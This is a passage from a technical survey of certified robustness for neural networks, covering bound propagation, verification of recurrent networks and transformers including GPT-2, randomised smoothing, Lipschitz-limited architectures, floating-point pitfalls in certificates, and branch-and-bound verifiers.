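On a sequential network, this is CROWN's recursion. In a residual block y = F(x) + x, the node x receives coefficients from both paths, and the program must wait for both sets before processing it. For each node, the program therefore counts the later nodes that have not yet passed back their coefficients, and queues the node only when the count reaches zero. A forward version instead carries linear bounds from the inputs towards the output.

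Xu and colleagues used the library for certified training of ResNeXt, a transformer, and DenseNet, in which each layer takes input from all earlier layers in its block. The same calculation can bound the effect of changes to the weights, if the user declares them as inputs. It can also bound the effect of word substitutions. Each word contributes separately to a linear bound, so a short dynamic program can find the worst combination of allowed synonyms.

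Xu and colleagues also reduced the computation for datasets with many classes. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a backward pass that bounds all the margins has to carry 199 rows of coefficients. They added the loss to the graph and bounded that single number instead, which made training about 100 times more efficient. This allowed the first certified training with linear bounds on Tiny ImageNet and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

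By 2026, researchers could do certified training of a residual network without new mathematics. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with CROWN-IBP through auto_LiRPA, for 200 passes at ε = 8/255, as one of several defences it audits. Memory remains a limit because standard implementations must fit all the weights and coefficient matrices on one graphics card, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They adapt two techniques from the training of large models to divide the matrices among several cards.

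### Recurrent networks and products

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. It can be written out as a graph without loops, with one copy of the network for each item, so a graph-based method can process it. LSTMs and GRUs, the most common recurrent networks before transformers, control their memory by multiplying stored values by "gates" between 0 and 1. This multiplication is difficult to handle because a change to the input affects both the value and the gate.

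In an ordinary layer, one factor of every product is a fixed weight. When both x and y are uncertain, the product xy is a curved surface, and a linear method has to enclose it between two planes. If x is at least ℓₓ and y is at least ℓᵧ, then (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ) ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives a lower plane:

xy ≥ ℓᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓℓᵧ

A similar inequality that uses the upper limit of x gives an upper plane. The gap between the product and the lower plane is (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ), which can be as large as the product of the widths of the two ranges. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the gap can reach 4, whereas the triangle for a ReLU with the same input range has a maximum error of ½.

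POPQORN, which *NLP Verification* (2024) describes as an early method for LSTMs and GRUs, bounds these operations with linear functions. *RNN-Guard* (2023) uses a pair of planes within a zonotope. Both methods give tighter bounds than intervals do, but errors still build up over long sequences.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) uses 50 documents to compare certified radii when the altered token (a word or part of a word) is next to the point where the network gives its answer and when it is further away. With intervals, the radius collapsed on both the GRU and the LSTM, meaning that the median radius at a distance of 128 tokens was no more than a thousandth of the radius at a distance of one. Small errors can cause this, since an interval that grows by 6% at each step is about 1,700 times wider after 128 steps.

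Zonotopes took 19 and 35 times as much computation as intervals on the two networks, yet fell far short of the study's prediction that they would keep at least a tenth of the original radius on 80% of the documents at 1,024 tokens. They kept that much on none of the documents for the GRU and on 24% for the LSTM.

Interval bounds did not become too loose to use on two newer sequence models, Mamba and an S4D-type model. Each memory cell in these models multiplies its previous value by a non-negative number and does not mix it with other cells. Interval arithmetic loses accuracy mainly when values that depend on each other should partly cancel, and this kind of memory allows little such cancellation.

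### Attention, softmax and layer normalisation

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, contain products of uncertain values in every attention layer. For each token, the layer multiplies the token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The rest of the calculation has three steps:

1. For each pair of tokens, compute a score, q·k/√d, where d is the length of the vectors. This is a sum of products in which both factors are uncertain.
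2. Apply the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials for that query. The results are positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Add up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Both factors are uncertain again.

The division in the second step loosens the bounds because the numerator also appears in the denominator. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a score between −½ and ½. Each exponential is then between 0.61 and 1.65. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a weight between 0.18 and 1.36, although a softmax weight cannot exceed 1. The true range is 0.27 to 0.73.

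Layer normalisation also divides by an uncertain quantity. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation of the entries. This divisor changes with the input, whereas batch normalisation in a trained network divides by a fixed number. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the bound on the quotient becomes very large.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) presents the first verifier for transformers and gives closed-form formulas for the planes that bound a product or a quotient. Earlier work on recurrent networks had searched for these planes by gradient descent, which would be too slow for the number of products in attention. Later methods obtained tighter bounds by propagating zonotopes. *NLP Verification* names one of them, DeepT, which can certify a transformer against synonym replacement.

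Exact verification is harder still. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) switches to auto_LiRPA for a standard transformer because solvers for linear arithmetic cannot represent exponentials or divisions exactly. On a small ReLU network, the CROWN bounds matched the exact certified radius. On the transformer, they could be compared only with the radius at which an attack succeeded, because there was no exact answer. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightens the bounds on softmax but leaves tight convex bounds on the products to future work. In May 2026, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still described transformer verification as at a very early stage.

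### How far the bounds reach into GPT-2

Two papers from September 2026 apply set-based verification to the 2019 language model GPT-2. In one, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of a language model with 124 million parameters, the smallest version of GPT-2. They use a kind of zonotope that also stores products of the unknowns, such as e₁e₂, so multiplying queries and keys adds no error.

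They also use the fact that softmax weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. From these ranges alone, the first and second could both be 0.5, so we can't prove that the first is the largest. But the lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Carrying these sets through many layers would require too much memory, so Zhang and colleagues replace the stack of layers with a linear approximation around the original input, plus an error term. They have a proven formula for the error but normally use a smaller estimate from sampled points, which they double as a safety margin for the end-to-end GPT-2 results. Sampling can miss the worst point, so these results are not certificates in the strict sense, although they found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. On a small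 artificial transformer, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven error, so using the proven value would make the error term at least 75 times larger.

The perturbations were also small. Zhang and colleagues changed the vectors that represent the tokens within radii of 0.001 to 0.002, which is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so a certificate does not cover replacing even one word. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method certified 41.1% of cases at about 2,700 seconds per sample, while sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9% of cases.

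Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider the much larger changes made by replacing words with synonyms. They conclude that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model and that bounds through attention often become too loose to use. They instead check individual layers of GPT-2, to bound how far a simpler, more interpretable network can differ from the layer it replaces. They derive the set of possible inputs to each layer from sampled sentences.

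These checks would prove something about the whole model only if each block's outputs lay within the set of inputs checked for the next block. At the sixth layer, the checked set was about five times too small. Better bounds alone could not certify every sentence, because GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

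For image classifiers, the leading certified training methods of 2026 still use IBP, but most no longer minimise a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR, from 2023, uses an attack to find a damaging input and then propagates a small box around that point instead of the whole ball. MTL-IBP, from 2024, mixes two losses directly:

α × (loss on the interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss on the attack's input)

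In the two-unit example with C = 3.5, IBP's margin of −0.5 gives a loss of 0.97, while the true worst margin of 1.5 gives 0.20. If the attack finds the worst input, the mixed loss is 0.59 with α = ½ and 0.28 with α = 0.1. A smaller α gives the interval bound less weight in training and usually leaves the network more accurate on ordinary images. The mixed loss does not certify robustness, because the attack may miss the worst input, so a separate verifier computes the certificates after training, as with random projections.

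Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the attack loss with one that trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the original. This adds only one forward pass of the teacher to the computation needed for the attack and the interval bounds. They report certified accuracy up to 5.4 percentage points higher than when the new network learns to match the teacher's internal features.

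Comparisons between such methods depend heavily on the settings used. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* therefore gives IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark to find the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR gained more than one percentage point on both measures over its earlier results. It generally had higher ordinary accuracy than MTL-IBP, which had slightly higher certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, MTL-IBP improved by about two points on both measures.

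At radius 8/255, the study finds only marginal improvement since IBP training began, and all four methods, including plain IBP, supplied some of the best combinations. The 2018 robust error of 67.96% corresponds to a certified accuracy of 32.04%.

Even these figures are probably optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly use the test images to choose their settings. In the study, choosing settings on separate images always gave worse results on CIFAR-10.

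### Why a seven-layer network is still the standard

The main comparisons in that study all use CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2021 and that is now the usual architecture for testing certified training. Keeping the same network makes new results comparable with old ones and limits the computation, which is already heavy. Certifying the chosen MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a complete verifier, although a shorter time limit would have cut this to 208 hours without changing the comparison.

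It is unclear whether a newer or larger architecture would do better. Xu and colleagues showed that certified training can work on DenseNet and ResNeXt, and Gowal and colleagues used larger networks than Wong and colleagues had. But the training methods changed too, so these results do not separate the two effects. When Wong and colleagues kept the training method fixed, their ResNet barely improved on their large sequential network at 2/255.

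Interval arithmetic gives some reason to expect little benefit from network size alone. Each unit fed by a wider layer adds up more radii, even when the changes in the underlying values would mostly cancel. Skip connections can make this worse. If a residual block computes F(x) = −x/2, its output is x + F(x) = x/2, so the true radius is half the input's. IBP adds the radii of the two paths and gets 1.5 times the input's radius, which is three times too large. After ten such blocks, the interval would be 59,049 times too wide. The linear bounds in auto_LiRPA combine the two coefficients first and give the exact answer.

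These errors depend on the weights, and training can in principle avoid them. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks with IBP certificates can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that they are small or that training will find them.

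## Certificates from added noise and from norm-limited layers, 2018 to 2026

The verifiers described so far carry ranges or linear bounds through every activation, so each new operation needs its own rule. Two other approaches avoid this. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input and uses only the network's outputs. The second approach returns to the norm products that were too loose to certify deep networks in 2017, but builds networks for which the product is close to the true rate of change.

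### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. For an image x, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to give when every pixel receives normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A small change to x barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the class probabilities change slowly even where f's output changes abruptly.

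Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first certificate for a classifier with added noise in 2018. They called their method PixelDP and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Bai Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be proved from the class probabilities alone.

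Suppose a classifier f assigns class A to at least a share p of the noisy copies of an image x, where p is more than ½, and an attacker then shifts x by δ. The certificate must hold for every such f, including the one for which A's share falls the most. This worst-case f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, and it assigns the rival class to the points that the shift makes relatively more likely.

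Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For A to have a share p at x, the boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away in the direction of the attack. The attack moves the centre of the noise ‖δ‖ closer to it, which leaves A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above ½ as long as the expression in brackets is positive. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore

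R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

In the two-unit example with C = 2.5, the margin is negative where x₁ > 1.25 or x₁ + |x₂| > 2.5. With σ = 1, a noisy copy of the centre (0, 0) falls in that region 13.3% of the time, so p = 0.867 and R = 1.11. The nearest point that the original network misclassifies is 1.25 from the centre.

### What the samples cost

For a real network no formula gives p, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

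1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many belong to that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

With σ = 0.5, for instance, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the radius is 1.15.

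The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.2σ with 10,000 samples, 3.8σ with 100,000 and 4.3σ with a million. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so Cohen and colleagues could use a standard ResNet-50 on full-size ImageNet images. They trained it on noisy images and certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A change of ℓ2 length 1.0 could alter 100 values by 25 brightness steps each, or 1,000 values by 8. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed small ResNet beat Wong and colleagues' certified ResNet of the same architecture at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the many weights that the earlier training method drove to zero.

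Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds, so they tested only 500 images. The full validation set of 50,000 would have taken 64 days.

Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) object that this can be unacceptable in security and finance. They add that the number of samples grows exponentially as the permitted chance of error, α, falls. This second point looks mistaken, because when all the samples agree, the number needed for a given radius is proportional to the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples.

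The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the base network f, so a deployed system has to take a vote over noisy copies of the input for every prediction. A prediction needs fewer copies than a certificate does. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker may also be able to force the system to abstain by pushing an image close to a tie.

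### Removing the noise first

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem applies unchanged, with the two networks together as the classifier f.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model, an image generator trained to reverse the gradual addition of noise. They matched the smoothing noise to the corresponding stage of this process and ran the model for a single step, because classifiers were less accurate on images denoised in many steps. The method used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, without retraining either. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose to 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0. At 3.0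 it was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained model.

Certification remained slow. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 samples per ImageNet image and report that the combined model takes 1.5 seconds per image, in batches of 32. A certificate takes about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or about four hours if it is the time for each noisy copy.

Later work mostly refines this design. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still certified only 250 ImageNet images.

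*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a local linear approximation of the network and reports certification nearly ten times faster. For ℓ1 balls of radius 3 on CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracy of 81.0%, against 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. A gain this large calls for caution because the results depend on how closely the approximation matches the network, whereas the sampling certificate works for any f.

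### Why the ℓ∞ norm is harder

The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in d dimensions are at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its center. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d.

| Data | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | 3.04 |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 12.2 |

Smoothing does well at the smallest of these radii. A version of Carlini and colleagues' model with a fine-tuned classifier certifies 65.5% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and a ball of that radius contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. Wong and colleagues' ResNet certified 53.9% at 2/255 in 2018, though without the extra training data used for the newer classifier. An ℓ2 radius of 12.2 is far larger than the radius in any ImageNet smoothing result described here.

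Two papers from February 2020 show that a better choice of noise would not fix the weak ℓ∞ guarantees of randomized smoothing in high dimensions. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution that gives an ℓ∞ guarantee for every base classifier. Such noise must have almost the same distribution after any shift within the ℓ∞ ball, including shifts to its distant corners. The paper proves that the variance must therefore grow in proportion to the input dimension d for at least 99% of the pixels, and concludes that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is almost optimal. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar limit for a large class of distributions that treat each pixel independently.

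*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit that bears more directly on certified accuracy. When d is large, no method that uses only the class probabilities can certify a useful share of inputs beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d, even if it chooses different noise for each image. Getting around this limit would require more information about the base classifier, which would make smoothing less general.

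Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, which makes these limits matter less. Averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the height and width can take about twice the σ. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius might stay constant as resolution rises instead of shrinking.

### Layers that preserve length

The second approach returns to the Lipschitz certificate, in which a margin of m gives a certified radius of m/K. K is the product of the layers' norms, so the norms must be limited to keep K small.

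Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made a small K part of the training objective. Their GloRo networks have one additional output, which stands for "not certified". Its score is the largest value of

rival's score + K·ε

over all the rival classes. If the predicted class still has the highest score, the prediction has a certificate. No training image carries the extra label, so an ordinary loss function pushes the network to make its predictions both correct and certifiable.

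The power method finds the norm of each layer by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the layer stretches most. During training, a few steps from the previous vector are enough. After training, the method must run to convergence once, and the same K then applies to every input. Leino and colleagues certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, compared with 42 minutes for the method of Wong and colleagues and more than ten hours for smoothing.

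At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, GloRo's certified accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.9% for Wong and colleagues' method and 64.2% for smoothing. The product of the GloRo network's layer norms was 15.8, and the network's true Lipschitz constant was at least 11.0. Whether a global constant is too coarse for a deep network depends on the training, although Hein and Andriushchenko had expected it to be too coarse. Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants can certify a set of points on one network, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions and has a global constant that certifies all those points.

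Other researchers build the norm limit into the layers. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Its norm is exactly 1, and multiplying the norms of several such matrices gives the exact norm of their product, not an overestimate. The Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), can produce these matrices. It gives an orthogonal matrix for any A with Aᵀ = −A, so training can adjust A freely within that condition.

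ReLU shortens vectors by setting negative values to zero. GroupSort instead sorts the values within small groups, which preserves the vector's length because only the order changes. MinMax, the version for pairs, outputs the larger value and then the smaller one. GloRo networks did better with MinMax than with ReLU, and the switch required no new derivation because both have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

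In the two-unit example, the norm product is exact for ℓ2. The first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, and the product is 2, which is also the margin's true slope where both units are active. For C = 2.5, the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25, the exact distance to the nearest misclassified point. For ℓ∞, the norm product was twice the true value. Leino and colleagues also found the product loose for ℓ∞ and worked mainly with ℓ2.

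### Residual networks designed around the bound

Hu and colleagues (2023) explain why the usual bound for a residual block x + F(x), 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of F, is loose. It is exact only if x and F(x) point in the same direction where the stretch is greatest, but random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. If F preserves length and its output is perpendicular to x, the block stretches x by √2, while the bound is 2. Over 12 such blocks, the bound would be 64 times too large.

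Their LiResNet leaves the activation out of the residual branch:

block(x) = x + Conv(x)

The sum is itself a single convolution, so the power method can find its norm directly. The activation comes after the block. Hu and colleagues trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 with the same method and compared their certified accuracy at 36/255:

| Blocks | No skip connections | Ordinary ResNet | LiResNet |
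|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Only LiResNet improved with depth, but the gain was small. Its skip connection helps training, even though each block could be written as one convolution.

Hu and colleagues also changed the loss for datasets with many classes. GloRo's extra output depends only on the closest competing class. Early in training on Tiny ImageNet, that class changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of images, so progress against one class could be undone when training shifted to another. The new loss penalises all competing classes at once.

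With these changes, an 86-million-parameter LiResNet reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues believe these were the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. The approach did not extend to transformers, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant and replacements with a finite constant gave much weaker results.

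*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled norm-limited networks to two billion parameters. Each training step moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, apart from small errors that a correction removes after each pass over the data. This takes less computation than rebuilding the matrix with a formula such as Cayley's.

LipNeXt also gave up convolutions. The paper proves that a filter that acts on one channel at a time and wraps around at the image's edges preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices for all mixing between channels.

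### Results and costs compared

The table lists ℓ2 results for both approaches. The LipNeXt results on ImageNet at the two radii come from separately trained networks.

| Data | Method | Parameters | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 | 857 million | 0.5 | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 | 857 million | 1.0 | 54.3% |
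| ImageNet | LiResNet, 2023 | 86 million | 0.14 | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 | 137 million | 0.5 | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt with generated training images, 2026 | 512 million | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt with generated training images, 2026 | 512 million | 0.42 | 55.8% |

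At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing certified more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, and even the 2019 ResNet-50 was well ahead. Part of the gap may come from the extra data used to train the 2022 classifier. Size alone has brought LipNeXt only modest gains. BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% at 36/255 using generated training images. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt scored half a point higher without them.

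Smoothing works with any architecture but requires a lot of computation when the network is used, with thousands of network runs per certificate and a vote over noisy copies of the input for each prediction. Norm-limited networks require more work during design and training, because every layer must have a known and preferably exact Lipschitz constant. A certificate then takes about one forward pass and has no sampling error.

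### Corners that straight pieces cannot follow

Even an exact Lipschitz constant may not give exact certificates. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) considers piecewise-linear networks, including those with ReLU or MinMax activations. In these networks, the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, and the points at distance ε from a corner form a curve. A Lipschitz certificate holds wherever the margin exceeds K·ε, but the edge of that region is also made of flat pieces, so it cannot match the curve.

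The mismatch grows with dimension. Leino imagines d perpendicular flat pieces meeting at a corner, with a cube of side ε just opposite. The certificate covers none of the cube, although only the points within ε of the corner are not robust. Those points fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten, where almost all of the cube is therefore robust but uncertified.

A network can approximate the curve with many short linear pieces, but this takes more units. Leino also proves that, without the restriction to linear pieces, any boundary a Lipschitz function can produce can also be produced by one whose certificates are exact, such as the distance to the boundary. This suggests using smooth activations, but the theorem does not show that training would find these functions. LipNeXt keeps a piecewise linear activation, although its last pooling step computes Euclidean lengths and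 is therefore not piecewise linear.

### When rounding breaks the certificate

Lipschitz certificates normally assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether their bounds are loose enough to cover rounding errors. The paper examined a certifier that has a formal proof of correctness and itself computes with exact fractions.

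Murray found false certificates on ordinary networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary digital images found no false certificates at the standard radii.

An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added one million to the bias of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer, then changed the output biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic this leaves the scores almost unchanged and does not affect the Lipschitz constants. But near one million, neighbouring numbers in the common 32-bit format are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the detail before the cancellation. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3, at least 24 of them falsely. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates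 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

A larger K cannot fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the exact network's K and requires the margin to exceed K·ε plus a separate rounding allowance that holds throughout the ball. The power method can also underestimate the norms, because it approaches their true values from below. Murray uses an iteration that approaches them from above and tracks its own rounding errors.

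The new check rejects all the false certificates the searches found and takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. It lowers certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors in higher precision before deployment recovers most of the loss. The proofs are machine-checked, but the program that runs the check has not been verified this way.

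Murray's experiments cover only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory excludes activations that themselves require rounding, such as the sigmoid and tanh. Low-precision formats make the problem more pressing for large models. LipNeXt, for example, trains in bfloat16, which has 8 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in the 32-bit format.

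## Branch and bound on graphics processors, 2018 to 2026

Determining whether an ordinary, unmodified network is robust at a given image takes a complete verifier. Smoothing certifies a noisy version of the classifier, and norm-limited networks need special layers and training. In 2017, the complete verifier Reluplex needed hours for some properties of networks with 300 ReLUs. Today's complete verifiers can settle many questions about ResNets with millions of weights. They still divide the problem into cases, but they use the fast bounds of incomplete methods to avoid most of them, and they run on graphics processors that bound thousands of cases at once.

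### Bound, split, repeat

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex, Planet and the mixed-integer solvers are all versions of branch and bound, a standard method for finding a global minimum. For a ReLU network it works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, this part of the problem is proved.
2. Otherwise, look for an input with a negative margin. If there is one, it is a counterexample and the search ends.
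3. If neither step settles the matter, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem in two. The ReLU's input is at least zero in one subproblem and at most zero in the other. Return to step 1 for each.

Solvers differ in how they compute the bound, which ReLU they split and which subproblem they try next. The two-unit example with C = 2.5, which no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can certify, needs two splits:

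| Subproblem | Bound on a₁ + a₂ | Bound on the margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | −0.5 | split the first ReLU |
| First inactive | ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 2 | 0.5 | proved |
| First active | (x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 3 | −0.5 | split the second ReLU |
| First active, second inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | 0.5 | proved |
| Both active | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | 0.5 | proved |

The first split does not improve the bound when the first ReLU is active, because the relaxation still allows a₂ to equal 1 at the corner (1, 1), where its true value is 0. When the first ReLU is inactive, one bound covers both states of the second ReLU. Branch and bound therefore needs three proofs instead of the four in an exhaustive check. In a larger network with 300 unstable ReLUs, proving a subproblem after ten splits removes 2²⁹⁰ combinations from the search.

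A verifier can split the range of an input instead of a ReLU. This works well for the aircraft-collision networks, which have five inputs, but it is infeasible for a CIFAR-10 image, where halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs once would create 2³⁰⁷² subproblems.

### Putting the split into the bound

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for each subproblem. CROWN's backward pass is much faster and runs well on a graphics processor, but it cannot enforce the condition that defines a subproblem. Although it can treat a split ReLU as linear, it still minimises the margin over the whole ball, including inputs that put the ReLU in its other state. The bound may therefore be too low to prove a true property even after the search has fixed every ReLU.

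β-CROWN, published in 2021, brings the condition back with a multiplier. Suppose the rival's score in the two-unit example also includes x₂, so that it equals a₁ + a₂ + x₂. If the first ReLU is inactive, then x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and a₁ = 0, and the upper line for a₂ gives

score ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 + x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1

Over the whole square this can reach 2. But x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this subproblem, so subtracting β(x₁ + x₂), for any β ≥ 0, can only raise the right-hand side. The inequality remains true, and its maximum over the square becomes

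score ≤ 1 + 2|½ − β|

With β = 0 the bound is 2, as before. With β = ½ it is 1, which is the true maximum.

Every non-negative choice of the multipliers β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve β by gradient steps and stop as soon as the margin is positive. The same steps also adjust the free slopes α. The calculation has the same form for every subproblem, so a graphics processor can handle a large batch of them together. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks, after computing tight ranges for the hidden units.

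After a few ReLUs are split, the others are still relaxed separately. Cutting planes reduce the remaining error by adding inequalities that link several units. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, as in the mixed-integer encoding. Once the search has proved the case with the first unit active and the second inactive, any remaining counterexample must satisfy s₁ ≤ s₂. Adding this inequality to the other subproblems helps because their relaxations allow s₁ and s₂ to take values between 0 and 1. GCP-CROWN (2022) gives each cut its own multiplier, and BICCOS (2024) derives cuts from subproblems that the search has already proved.

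GenBaB (2024) extends splitting to functions other than the ReLU by dividing their input ranges. For a product xy with both factors between −1 and 1, splitting x's range at zero reduces the largest error of the enclosing planes from 4 to 2, and splitting y's as well reduces it to 1. One split makes a ReLU exactly linear, but a product or a tanh remains curved after any number of splits, so the search may take extremely long when the true margin is close to zero.

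### Training networks that need fewer splits

The network matters as much as the search. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, kept the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues and changed the training. For each ReLU whose input ranges from ℓ to u, they added this term to the training loss:

−tanh(1 + u·ℓ)

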